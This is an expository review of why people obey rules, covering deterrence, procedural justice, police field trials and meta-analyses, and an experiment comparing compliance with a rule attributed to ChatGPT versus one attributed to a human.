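# Whether people will comply with rules set or enforced by AI systems

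## Why people obey rules, and what fair treatment is supposed to add

Police forces, courts, tax offices and employers can watch only a small part of what people do, so they depend on most people following most rules unwatched. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have long disagreed about why people do so. One explanation is that they fear the penalty. Another is that they feel they ought to obey an authority they regard as legitimate. A large body of work in social psychology links that feeling to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision and how it treats people while making it. The psychologists who developed this idea had human officials in mind, such as a judge hearing both sides or a police officer at the roadside. Software now does some of the same work, such as recording speeding, calculating benefit debts and removing online posts. Whether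 people will comply with such systems depends partly on which of these explanations is right, and partly on whether a machine can provide what people want from fair treatment.

### Compliance, acceptance and legitimacy

Compliance means doing what a rule or decision requires, so behaviour is its only measure. Acceptance means saying that a decision or decision-maker is tolerable, fair or preferable to the alternative. Suppose a driver gets a speeding fine and thinks the limit is absurd and the fine a way of raising money. If she pays it and slows down at that spot from then on, she has complied without accepting the decision. Her neighbour might accept his own fine, telling an interviewer that it was fair, and still go on speeding.

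Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has a right to obedience, whatever the penalty for disobeying. For example, a driver may find a speed limit silly but keep to it on an empty road because they think the council is entitled to set it. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes people who hold this belief as deferring to rules voluntarily, out of obligation. Levi, Sacks and Tyler divide legitimacy into the sense of obligation, which they call "value-based legitimacy", and the resulting compliance, which they call "behavioral legitimacy". The second label can be confusing because fear of a speed camera could produce the same behaviour without any sense of obligation, so it is safer to use "legitimacy" only for the belief. The belief also does not show that an authority deserves it. Levi and colleagues point out that governments have often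 used their legitimacy to win support for morally dubious laws.

Researchers have not always distinguished obedience from approval. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of three decades of research on procedural fairness, notes that some studies use the word "compliance" for an attitude. A reader who takes the word literally will mistake evidence that people approve for evidence that they obey.

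### Deterrence

Deterrence is compliance that the expected penalty produces. Its logic needs only three quantities: the gain from breaking the rule (g), the penalty (f) and the chance of detection (p). A person who cares about nothing else complies when

p × f > g.

If breaking the rule is worth 100 and the fine is 400, the chance of detection must exceed 100/400, or 25%, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The expected penalty is 80 at a 20% chance of detection and 120 at a 30% chance.

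Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern form to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Becker saw that an authority can trade the size of a fine against the chance of detection. A fine of 4,000 with a 2.5% chance of detection carries the same expected penalty as a fine of 400 with a 25% chance, and it needs far fewer inspectors. People who dislike risk will fear the rare large fine more, which complicates the trade. Automation makes it more practical to combine a high chance of detection with a modest fine, because checking one more car costs very little once the cameras are installed.

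The simple condition assumes that the authority never gets a case wrong. Let a be the chance that it acquits a guilty person whose case it examines, and c the chance that it penalises an innocent one. If guilty and innocent people are equally likely to come under examination, the condition becomes

(1 − a − c) × p × f > g.

Penalising the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty does, because a careful driver who may be fined anyway has less to gain from being careful. With both error rates at 10%, the chance of detection in the example must rise from 25% to just over 31% to compensate. With both at 50%, decisions are no more accurate than a coin toss, and no fine of any size will deter anyone. So outcome quality, meaning whether decisions are correct, affects behaviour even among people who are wholly selfish and don't care how politely they are treated. It differs from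 outcome favourability, which is whether the decision goes the person's way, since a guilty driver who is acquitted gets a favourable outcome of poor quality.

Fear of punishment deters people only where they might be caught, and police officers cannot be everywhere at once, as Nix (2021) notes in *Procedural Justice in Policing*. Some people obey a rule simply because it is a rule. In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, which drew on a survey of Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that beliefs about legitimacy matter more to most people than the risk of punishment, and that those beliefs depend largely on how fairly the authorities behave.

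### The elements of fair treatment

Researchers on policing usually name four elements of fair treatment, which a traffic stop can illustrate: voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and trustworthy motives. Voice is the chance to give one's side to the decision-maker, before or after the decision, as when the driver explains that a branch was hiding the sign. Neutrality is applying the same rules to everyone, on the facts and without bias, so that the officer would have stopped any car at that speed. Respectful treatment means dealing with the driver politely and as an individual with standing and rights. Trustworthy motives refers to the driver's belief that the officer is considering her needs and trying to be fair, rather than just filling a quota. Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, group voice and neutrality under how an authority makes decisions, and respect and trust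 under how it treats people. This grouping matters for software because it can plausibly do well on one pair and badly on the other.

Researchers took about fifteen years to settle on this list. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the field with a 1975 book that analysed procedures by who has process control, meaning control over the presentation of evidence and argument, and who has decision control, meaning control over the result. Two people who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but can still refuse the settlement. In an idealised adversarial trial they hand the decision to a judge but keep the right to argue their case. Before an inquisitor who both investigates and rules, they keep neither kind of control. Later writers call process control "voice".

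Gerald Leventhal (1980) listed six standards a procedure should meet: consistency across people and over time, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation of those whom the decision affects, and ethicality, meaning agreement with general moral standards. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, remarked on how little the two schemes overlap. Only representation appears in both, and Leventhal left it unclear whether that meant a chance to argue one's case or a share in making the decision.

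Leventhal's list of fairness standards includes accuracy, so a person who calls a procedure fair may partly mean that it gets the right answer. This makes it hard to weigh fairness and outcome quality against each other as separate things. The standards can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of magistrates who want to fit each punishment to the individual offender, and so need the freedom to give very different sentences for the same crime, at the expense of consistency. Having a machine apply a rule identically to everyone makes decisions consistent but removes the freedom to fit them to the individual.

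In their 1988 book, Allan Lind and Tyler disagreed with Thibaut on the main point and gave respect and trust a central role. They argued that people treat a procedure as information about their place in the group. In 1992 they extended the argument from particular decisions to obedience in general. Combined with *Why People Obey the Law*, their argument implies that fair treatment raises legitimacy, which in turn raises compliance. Either effect could be weak, and legitimacy could instead raise perceived fairness, since a driver who already thinks well of the police may find the same roadside stop fairer than a driver who does not.

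### Two explanations of why procedure matters

Thibaut and Walker's own explanation was instrumental. People who must let someone else decide their case have lost direct control of the result, and the chance to present evidence is the next best way to protect it. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) state the instrumental model in terms of self-interest, saying that people care about what they materially gain or lose from the outcome. In a less selfish version, people value a fair procedure because it corrects mistakes. Tyler and Sevier, in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, describe this version for criminal courts, where the public may care about procedure because it helps establish the truth and punish people justly. In both versions procedure is a means, so people would have no reason to want a hearing if another method produced equally good results.

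On the relational account, people take a fair procedure as a sign that they have standing in their group. MacCoun explains that belonging to a group brings benefits nobody could get alone, but it also means letting others make decisions, and those others may neglect or exploit you. People therefore watch for signs of where they stand. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) add that people draw part of their self-worth from membership, and judge their status by how the group's important representatives, such as judges and police officers, treat them. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, define fairness by three judgments: that the authority means well, that it treats one with the dignity due to a full member, and that it decides on an open and accurate assessment of the facts. They argue that voice affects fairness through these three judgments, because people who get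 a hearing take it as a sign of inclusion.

The two explanations usually predict the same thing, since a hearing both improves the decision and shows regard for the person. Their predictions differ when speaking cannot change the result. For example, three groups might face the same decision, with one having no say, one speaking beforehand, and one speaking only after the authority has announced a decision it will not revise. If people value a say as a means to a better result, those who speak too late should find the procedure no fairer than those who never speak. If they value it as a sign of standing, those who speak too late should find it fairer. Both explanations are consistent with people finding it fairer still to speak beforehand, so the comparison that distinguishes them is between speaking too late and not speaking at all.

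The test is hard to run cleanly because people may suspect that a "final" decision could still change, or hope that what they say will help them next time. Either thought gives late voice some instrumental value. Also, the relational account does not imply that any opportunity to talk is enough. MacCoun recounts a case in which members of the Los Angeles city council visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against his client, the owner of a strip club. An appeal court held that citizens had a right to courteous treatment. The lawyer was formally allowed to speak, but the council's inattention still conveyed disregard for his client's standing. If late voice has no effect in a study, the reason might therefore be that people care only about outcomes, or that nobody seemed to be listening.

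If the relational account is right, authorities can also use fair treatment to manipulate people. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers had agreed on terms but one client wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story, and then agreed to the settlement. This may have been kind, but it took little effort. An authority that can get people to agree by holding a hearing that changes nothing has less reason to get its decisions right.

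### What each account implies for an algorithm

These theories predate the use of algorithms as authorities, so the predictions have to come from the definitions.

If people value procedure as a means to good decisions, they should not object to a machine as such. A program does not tire or hold grudges, and it applies the same rule to every case. If it also makes fewer mistakes than an official, and appeals against it work, people should judge it at least as fair. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a program can make the same mistake every time, such as misreading one kind of payslip. Voice would matter only as far as the program could use what people told it. Many may doubt that software can take account of a circumstance such as a branch hiding a road sign, and rate it as less fair for that reason, but proof that it does correct such errors should bring their ratings back up.

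The relational account's forecast for machines is less favourable and less definite. Neutrality still counts in a machine's favour. But an officer's courtesy is informative because the officer could have been rude, whereas a polite template is the same for everybody. If people believe that a program has no motives and no opinion of them, then explaining themselves to it does nothing for their standing, and they should go on finding it less fair even after they learn that it is accurate. They may also conclude that the agency that installed the program did not think their case was worth an official's time. Someone who expects contempt or prejudice from officials, however, could welcome a machine.

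It is also uncertain how much weight people will give to how an AI system treats them. Lind and colleagues suggest that people attend most to whichever element of fairness seems at risk. With a biased police force that would be neutrality, and with an algorithm it would presumably be voice and respect, so good treatment would matter more than it does with human officials. But treatment conveys standing in a group only when it comes from someone who represents the group. If people do not see a program as a representative, they may stop looking to it for respect and judge it by its results, and treatment would then matter less. The theory does not establish which will happen, so experiments are needed to find out.

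All of this concerns what people think of an algorithm, not whether they comply with it. If a camera reliably catches nearly every speeding car, a fine slightly larger than what drivers gain by speeding will deter them, even if they all resent it. Legitimacy would matter where the system cannot detect violations, such as on the stretch of road beyond the camera or when cash earnings leave no record for a program to check.

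## Evidence from human authorities: voice experiments and police trials

Fair treatment may improve people's opinion of an authority without making them more obedient, so each effect needs its own evidence. The effect on opinion has much better support. Psychologists have tested it mainly in laboratories, where an experimenter can give everyone the same outcome and vary only the procedure. Evidence on obedience comes mainly from criminologists' surveys and, more recently, from randomised trials in which some police officers change how they talk to the public.

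### Voice in the laboratory

Folger (1977), in *Distributive and procedural justice*, examined how having a voice and getting better outcomes over time jointly affect people's sense of inequity. Research of this kind established the fair process effect. According to *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma*, a 2021 review, this effect means that people who have a voice in a decision about who gets what see the outcome as fairer, whatever they receive.

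In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley investigated why voice has this effect by comparing late voice with no voice. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for how much to produce. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Others could give it only after the experimenter had announced the goal, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say.

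The main experimental support for the relational account is that students who spoke too late to influence the decision rated the procedure as fairer than students who never spoke. Students who spoke in time to influence it gave higher ratings still, so the chance of influence also mattered. However, the stakes were low, and nobody in the experiment had to obey a rule they would have preferred to break.

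Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham (2017), in *More Money, More Problems?*, found an effect of late voice where people had more to lose, at a garment firm in India. More workers quit after a scheduled pay rise, especially those whose expectations had been furthest from the rise they got. Just after the rise, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of workers a survey asking for feedback on job conditions and supervisors, which almost entirely removed the increase in quitting. The survey could not change the wage, which management had already fixed, although workers may have hoped it would improve other things later. The study shows that voice changed what people did as well as what they said, though staying in a job is not compliance with a rule.

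### When the outcome is bad

Enforcement mostly gives people outcomes they do not want, so the effect of procedure on people who lose matters most. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 independent samples, in settings that included layoffs, pay freezes, smoking bans and arbitration hearings. They found that people reacted worst when the procedure was unfair and the outcome was unfavourable or unfair. Fair procedure made the most difference when the outcome was bad, and the outcome made the most difference when the procedure was unfair.

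Some invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the shape of this result:

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | 2 | 5.5 |
| Fair procedure | 5 | 6 |

In this example, a fair procedure adds 3 points for people who lose and half a point for people who win. A good outcome adds 3.5 points after an unfair procedure and 1 point after a fair one.

If the real pattern looks like this, whether procedure matters more than outcomes in a survey depends on how many people had a bad outcome. Suppose that nine in ten did. The average effect of procedure is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.75 points. If nine in ten had a good outcome, it is only 0.75 points. The average effect of the outcome is 2.25 points in both surveys, provided that half the people with each outcome met a fair procedure. Procedure would therefore seem to matter more than the outcome in the first survey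 and much less in the second, even though people in both react in the same way.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four possible explanations for the pattern. One is Robert Folger's referent cognitions theory, which holds that people resent a loss most when they can easily imagine that a proper procedure would have spared them. Another is self-interest, since people who have just lost need to know whether the procedure will give them a better chance next time. Both suggest that people will look harder at how a benefits office reached its decision if it stopped their benefits than if it approved their claim.

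Many of the studies in the review measured attitudes, such as commitment to an employer, but a 1993 experiment by Jerald Greenberg measured theft. Greenberg had people do a clerical task and paid only some of them in proportion to their performance. He also varied whether the method of judging their work was valid, and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Participants then had a chance to take money that was not theirs. They stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. In this experiment, bad treatment led people to break a rule, but they stole from the person who had underpaid them, so the result does not show that they would have broken anyone else's rules.

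The usual size of the effect remains unclear because Brockner and Wiesenfeld considered the measures too varied to average and gave details only of studies that had found a significant interaction on at least one main measure. Their review does show the pattern in many kinds of setting, including samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

### The Chicago survey

Tyler took the question from laboratories and workplaces to the law in his Chicago survey, the basis of *Why People Obey the Law*. He interviewed 1,575 residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, disturbing the neighbours, drunk driving and shoplifting. The survey therefore measured self-reported compliance, and most of the offences were minor.

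Tyler then compared possible reasons for obeying: legitimacy, the perceived risk of punishment, the disapproval of friends and family, and respondents' own moral views. He used regression, which estimates how closely each factor goes with compliance while holding the others constant. He measured legitimacy as a felt obligation to obey together with support for the authorities. Nix reports that legitimacy predicted compliance independently of age, gender, race, income and education. The perceived risk of punishment added little once the other factors were included. The best predictor was personal morality, meaning whether respondents thought the act itself was wrong. Later summaries often omit this result, which matters for how far an authority can win obedience by behaving well.

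Tyler asked people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts about the result and, separately, about how the authorities had behaved. Their views of legitimacy followed the procedure more closely than the result. But according to Nix, people counted "the quality of the decisions" and the opportunity to correct errors as part of fair procedure. The survey therefore supports the claim that procedure matters more to legitimacy than getting one's way, but gives little evidence on whether procedure matters more than accuracy.

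Later surveys have mostly supported Tyler's findings. In New York and Slovenia, people who thought the police were fair also thought them more legitimate, and people who thought them more legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. Exceptions include Ghana and South Africa, where police fairness seems to have mattered less than effectiveness, possibly because people who feel unsafe care more about whether the police can protect them.

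A few researchers have observed behaviour directly. Nix describes a study by Dai and colleagues, who analysed observers' records of 2,671 encounters between police and citizens in Cincinnati. People were less likely to be noncompliant during the encounter when officers gave them a voice, but not every element of fair treatment had a detectable effect. Observers' records are better evidence than telephone interviews about how people parked last year, but officers may find it easier to listen to people who are already cooperating, which could partly explain the result.

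### The objection that correlation is not cause

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised the same worry about the wider research in a 2017 review, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*. They accepted that people who think the police are fair also tend to obey the law, but argued that researchers had not shown that thinking the police are fair causes people to obey. Most of the evidence came from surveys that asked about both at one time, which cannot rule out two other explanations.

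One is that a common cause could explain both people's opinions of the police and their behaviour. People with steady jobs, close families and a stake in their neighbourhood have more to lose from breaking the law, and they may also think better of the police. Nix suggests another common cause, citing Justin Pickett and colleagues, who found that people's views of the police are anchored in a broader sense of how fairly people treat one another. Someone who thinks most people behave decently may give the police the benefit of the doubt and also keep to the rules, without one causing the other. Researchers can adjust only for the causes they have measured, such as income and age.

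The other explanation is reverse causation, in which defiance provokes unfair treatment. Nix and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving officers from two police agencies a written account of a routine encounter and randomly varying the citizen's race and demeanour. Officers who read about a disrespectful and noncompliant citizen were less likely to say that treating the person fairly was important. The citizen's race made no difference. Officers may act differently in a real encounter than they say they would, but the result is some evidence for reverse causation.

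Tyler replied in the same year with *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?*, which defended the research as a sufficient basis for police reform and pointed to a wider body of work on several kinds of authority. The reply is partly persuasive, because laboratory experiments avoid both problems, since the experimenter decides who gets a voice, and they show clearly that procedure affects perceived fairness. They are much less helpful on whether a driver who was stopped politely will speed less the next month. To find that out, researchers need to change how the police behave and then observe what the public does, which Nagin and Telep also asked for.

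The objection disputes only the claim that police courtesy makes people comply. Courtesy could still be worthwhile because people are entitled to it, even if it never prevented a crime.

### Trials at the roadside and in crime hot spots

The Queensland Community Engagement Trial was the first randomised field trial of procedural justice in policing. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to usual practice or to a script that covered the four elements of fair treatment. Officers using the script explained that they were stopping cars at random, to convey neutrality, and talked about road deaths, to show that their motive was safety. They also invited the driver to raise concerns and thanked the driver at the end. The scripted conversation lasted about a minute and a half. Usual practice took less than half a minute and involved little beyond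 the required instructions.

Officers handed survey forms to about 21,000 drivers, and roughly 13% replied. According to Nix, the script led drivers to see the police as much more legitimate, which in turn made them say they were more willing to cooperate, for example by reporting crimes. The trial therefore supports the claim that fair treatment increases perceived legitimacy. It did not measure whether drivers later drank less before driving. Because the response rate was low, it also doesn't show how the other 87% felt about a longer conversation at the roadside.

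Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tested the idea in Scotland during a road-safety campaign over the winter of 2013–14. They sorted road police units into matched pairs and gave one randomly chosen unit in each pair key messages for officers to convey and a leaflet for drivers. This time the intervention did not improve trust in the police or their perceived legitimacy. If anything, drivers stopped by these units became less satisfied relative to the comparison group.

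Several differences could explain the conflict. Scottish officers did not follow a fixed script, and they already talked to drivers during ordinary stops, so there was less room for improvement than at Queensland's hurried checkpoints. MacQueen and Bradford later looked into what had gone wrong and found that poor communication had left some officers feeling unfairly treated by their own managers, which may have affected how they dealt with drivers. On this reading, the trial did not deliver fairer treatment, so it could not test the effects of fairer treatment. The failure is still informative for police forces that adopt procedural justice as a policy, because they will also have to rely on reluctant officers to deliver it.

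The Scottish trial also illustrates Nagin and Telep's point unusually clearly. Bradford and colleagues analysed the answers of 816 drivers who took part. Drivers who thought the officer had treated them fairly identified more strongly with their community and said they were less likely to speed or run a red light in future. This correlation is consistent with the theory, but in the same trial, changing what officers did had not improved trust or legitimacy. Differences between drivers, or between encounters that the researchers did not control, could explain the correlation.

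David Weisburd and colleagues came closest to measuring compliance itself in *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022). They selected 120 crime hot spots, small areas with a lot of recorded crime, in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them received extra patrols, but in half of them the officers had first taken a course of about 40 hours on procedural justice. Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests than the other officers, and recorded crime was 14% lower in their hot spots than in the others.

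Residents near the trained officers were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Their views of police legitimacy, however, did not improve significantly, so crime fell without a measurable change in the belief that is supposed to make people obey when they are treated fairly. The survey sampled ordinary households, so it may have missed a change among the few people who commit most of the crimes. The course may also have made officers better at calming disputes, which would reduce crime even if nobody came to see the police as more legitimate. Only 28 officers patrolled the hot spots, so some of the difference could reflect who they were. The result is nevertheless the best evidence that training in fair treatment can change behaviour, and it counts against the fear that gentler policing must increase crime.

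### Pooled evidence

Individual studies conflict, so it helps to pool them, although the result depends on which studies are included. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett, Davis and colleagues, 2013) pooled evaluations of police-led interventions and found that the interventions improved satisfaction and confidence, compliance and cooperation, and perceived procedural justice. The effect on legitimacy was also positive but not statistically significant, which fits poorly with a theory that explains compliance mainly through legitimacy.

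Their review included any police intervention that explicitly aimed to improve legitimacy or used at least one element of procedural justice in its dialogue with citizens. These criteria covered community policing, restorative justice conferences and neighbourhood programmes that change many things at once. When such a programme succeeds, the cause may be fair treatment, or it may be that residents were glad to see more officers. The review also combined compliance and cooperation in a single measure, although a person who becomes more willing to report a burglary does not necessarily become more law-abiding.

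Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger addressed compliance more directly in a meta-analysis of 64 studies, published in 2019. They split the association between procedural justice and compliance into a part that runs through legitimacy and a part that does not. Write a for the link from procedural justice to legitimacy, b for the link from legitimacy to compliance, and c for whatever direct link remains. The whole association is then

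a × b + c.

All three links were significant across the full set of studies, though the direct link was weak. When Walters and Bolger looked only at studies that followed people over time, links a and b remained significant but link c did not. Nix also reports that results varied widely between studies and that there were signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive findings.

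The disappearance of the direct link is consistent with the theory, because c should be zero if fair treatment works entirely by raising legitimacy. But any effect on compliance then has to pass through two links, and the product of two modest numbers is small. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.2, an improvement of one standard deviation in perceived fairness, which is a large change, would raise compliance by only 0.08 standard deviations (a × b). Even that assumes both links are causal, which following people over time makes more plausible but does not establish.

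The figure of 0.4 for the first link is realistic. A later meta-analysis of 123 studies of policing, covering about 200,000 people, found an average correlation of 0.41 between procedural justice and legitimacy. Differences in perceived fairness account for about a sixth of the variation in legitimacy (0.41 squared is 0.17). The correlation was stronger among younger people and in more developed countries, and did not clearly differ by ethnicity. Social identity explained part of the correlation, because people who thought the police were fair identified more strongly with the police or with the community they represent, as the relational account predicts. The meta-analysis did not examine compliance, so it adds no evidence that fair treatment makes people obey.

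### When people agree with the person being punished

The research so far mostly concerns rules that people accept in principle, such as those against drunk driving. Recent experiments have tested what happens when people think the punished act was right. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, asked 528 adults to read about a man who had used a megaphone at a peaceful protest in a park. The police had given him a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Half the participants read that he was protesting against government corruption, and the others that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty.

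On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who read about the corruption protest rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15, against 4.50 in the other group. They were also less willing to obey those police in general, averaging 4.78 against 5.49. A second experiment asked about one new rule, a night-time closure of the park, so that everyone would have the same law in mind. The gap was smaller (5.48 against 5.93), but it remained even though the rule had nothing to do with the punishment people objected to.

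The third experiment compared the effects of moral agreement and procedural justice. Alam and Rai told some of the 608 participants that the police department had a reputation for transparency and fairness, and told others that people often criticised it for corruption and bias. The good reputation raised legitimacy from 3.48 to 4.10, but agreement with John's cause had a larger effect, lowering it from 4.34 to 3.24. Agreement also reduced willingness to obey from 5.34 to 4.80, while the department's reputation made no difference. The same pattern appeared among 272 people with criminal records, and in a fifth experiment on a milder issue, in which the police punished John for handing out fliers either against littering or in favour of people's freedom to litter.

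The third experiment raises a further problem for the standard theory. Among its participants, each extra point of legitimacy went with about half a point more willingness to obey. If legitimacy caused that whole difference, a reputation for fairness, which raised legitimacy by 0.62 points, should have raised willingness by about 0.3 points, but it did not raise it at all. Either the reputation also had a hidden effect in the opposite direction, or part of the association between legitimacy and willingness is not causal. The second possibility is Nagin and Telep's objection, which here arises within a randomised experiment.

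The findings from John's case may not generalise far. Participants said what they would do about imaginary police, and people who say they would defy an officer may comply when they meet one. The experiments also represented fair treatment only through a sentence about the department's reputation. Nobody listened to the participants or treated them with respect, so the experiments barely test the relational account. Finally, participants may have seen a severe penalty for a peaceful protest against corruption as evidence of bias, so some of what Alam and Rai count as a moral reaction may be a judgment about procedure. Their litter experiment reduces this last problem by leaving corruption out of the story.

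Their finding also fits earlier work. Alam and Rai describe a national survey experiment in which participants imagined that the US Supreme Court had either upheld or overturned legal abortion, with or without first giving people a voice. Voice made the decision seem more legitimate only to people without strong moral convictions about abortion. Those with strong convictions judged the court mainly by whether it had ruled their way. Similarly, in Tyler's Chicago data, personal morality predicted compliance better than legitimacy did.

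### Does procedure outweigh outcomes?

Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on the outcome, while their view of the institution behind it depends more on the procedure. There is strong evidence, from both experiments and surveys, that fair procedure improves people's opinion of a decision and of the authority that made it. The effect is largest among people who lose, whose compliance an authority most needs to secure.

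Moderate evidence links fair procedure to legitimacy. Fair procedure usually predicts legitimacy better than a favorable outcome does, but trials in Queensland and Scotland had conflicting results on whether police can raise legitimacy by changing how they talk to people. A strong moral objection to a punishment can also matter more than a reputation for fairness.

The evidence does not show that procedure matters more than outcomes for compliance. The hot-spots trial makes it likely that training officers in fair treatment can reduce crime in some places, but it did not compare the effects of better treatment and better decisions. Most of the other studies did not either. They usually compare procedure with how favourable the outcome was, and they often count accuracy as part of procedure, although an authority can become more accurate without becoming more polite. So the evidence from human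 authorities cannot settle how people would respond to an authority that is accurate but offers no hearing.

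## A rule set by ChatGPT: the coins experiment

The authority in the police trials and workplace studies was always a human, so they cannot show whether people would obey a machine in the same position. A direct test is to give two groups the same rule but tell them it came from different sources. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) did this in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, using a rule that nobody enforced and that cost people money to follow.

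### The task

Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth $0.10 each. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign, which would turn into a plus sign at some point. The rule in the instructions was to press the button only after the sign had changed.

The change came after 12 seconds, though participants did not know this beforehand. They could earn $2.00 by pressing at once but at most $0.80 by waiting for the sign, so obeying cost $1.20. Pressing early saved no time, because everyone had to wait the full 20 seconds. Before starting, participants had to calculate correctly what they would earn by pressing at two different moments, which made it fairly plain that breaking the rule carried no penalty.

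The 977 participants were Americans recruited in December 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The instructions told 487 of them that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 that a US Prolific user had. Nothing else about the task differed. Participants also had to answer a question about who had chosen the rule, and saw the answer again just before the coins appeared.

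The researchers wrote the rule themselves, then asked others whether they would introduce it. In an earlier pilot, 28% of 291 Prolific users said yes. GPT-5 mini, a small version of ChatGPT, answered yes in 45 of 100 separate chats, while the larger GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 consistently answered no. "ChatGPT's rule" therefore means a rule that one version of ChatGPT sometimes endorsed, though participants did not know this.

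### The result and its margin of error

Suri and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that more people would follow the human's rule. But 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's, which works out to 313 people who followed the rule in each group.

To see how much a difference of 0.4 points could be off by chance, take the standard error of a difference between two proportions:

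√(0.643 × 0.357 / 487 + 0.639 × 0.361 / 490) ≈ 0.031.

A 95% interval extends about twice that far, or six percentage points, in each direction, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6 points in the human's favour to 6.4 points in ChatGPT's favour. This rules out a strong reluctance to obey ChatGPT in this task, but not a mild one. If a rule applied to a million people, compliance that was five points lower would mean 50,000 more violations. Narrowing the interval to two points in each direction would take about nine times as many participants.

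Suri and colleagues also ran a formal equivalence test that counted any difference below 6.7 points as negligible, and the result passed. The threshold came from an earlier experiment's upper estimate of how far people change their behaviour to please the experimenter. It is reasonable for a laboratory task, but a tax office might not consider a six-point drop in compliance negligible.

A bigger problem is that the human in the comparison, an anonymous Prolific user, had no more right to give orders than ChatGPT. The researchers also announced the rule and said that it applied to everyone, so both groups may have been obeying the researchers. In the team's earlier work, compliance hardly changed when the rule came from the experimenter, a supporter of the participant's own political party, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. The equal rates may therefore mean that people care little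 where an arbitrary rule comes from, rather than that they grant ChatGPT the legitimacy they would grant a human official. Participants did notice the source. When asked whether the rule had felt as if it came from a real person, they averaged 3.43 out of 5 for the human's rule and 2.45 for ChatGPT's.

### Why anyone followed the rule

Deterrence predicts that nobody should have waited for the sign. The expected penalty was zero and the gain from disobeying was up to $1.20. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, set out a framework called CRISP that lists the other possible reasons. It treats conformity with a rule (C) as depending on four things:

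C = f(R, I, S, P).

R stands for intrinsic respect for rules, which leads a person to follow a rule whatever others do or think. I stands for extrinsic incentives, such as fines and forgone earnings. S stands for social expectations, which are beliefs about how many others follow the rule and how many disapprove of breaking it. P stands for social preferences, or concern for how one's behaviour affects others. The framework does not specify how the four combine, so it serves as a checklist and cannot predict a compliance rate.

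In the coins task, social preferences give participants no reason to follow the rule, because nobody else loses anything when they break it, and the incentives favor breaking it. That leaves respect for rules and social expectations to explain why nearly two thirds of people waited. CRISP doesn't treat legitimacy as a separate factor, so a belief that the rule-setter was entitled to obedience would presumably show up as respect for the rule.

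Gächter and colleagues tested the framework on 14,034 people, mostly with a task in which participants moved a circle past a red traffic light and lost money the longer they took. Between 55% and 70% waited for green. In one comparison, 70% of people who went straight to the task complied, but only 58% of those who first answered questions about what waiting would cost did, so inattention probably explains some of the obedience. Some online participants may also have obeyed because they feared losing their pay for the study, but 60% of students waited when the researchers repeated the task in a university laboratory.

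Without any added reason to obey, 55% of participants complied. The researchers then added reasons. When breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose by about seven points, slightly more than the largest difference between ChatGPT and a human that the coins experiment could not rule out. When rule-breakers also faced a 90% chance of losing all their earnings, 78% complied. The rest broke the rule even though doing so would leave them with an average of 2 of the 20 money units, compared with 8 to 10 for waiting.

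### What other people do

After the coins task, Suri and colleagues asked participants what they thought others had done and would approve of. The answers barely depended on who had set the rule. The average guess was that 68% of people had followed ChatGPT's rule and 67% the human's, both slightly above the true figures. Participants who thought more people had obeyed were more likely to have obeyed themselves. But they guessed after making their own choice, and someone who had just given up $1.20 may have preferred to think that most others had done the same.

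Another set of questions avoids this problem. Participants chose whether to follow the rule at each of five levels of others' disapproval, and then at each of five levels of others' compliance, knowing that one of these choices might determine their bonus.

| Situation | ChatGPT's rule | Human's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% of others follow the rule | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| 81–100% of others follow the rule | 65.9% | 69.6% |
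| 0–20% of others disapprove of breaking it | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| 81–100% of others disapprove of breaking it | 73.9% | 79.6% |

Compliance rose steeply with what others did and thought, whether a human or ChatGPT had set the rule. People followed the human's rule slightly more often in every row, as the researchers had originally predicted. The largest gap, 5.7 points, would be suggestive if it were the only comparison, but it is not significant after adjusting for the number of levels tested.

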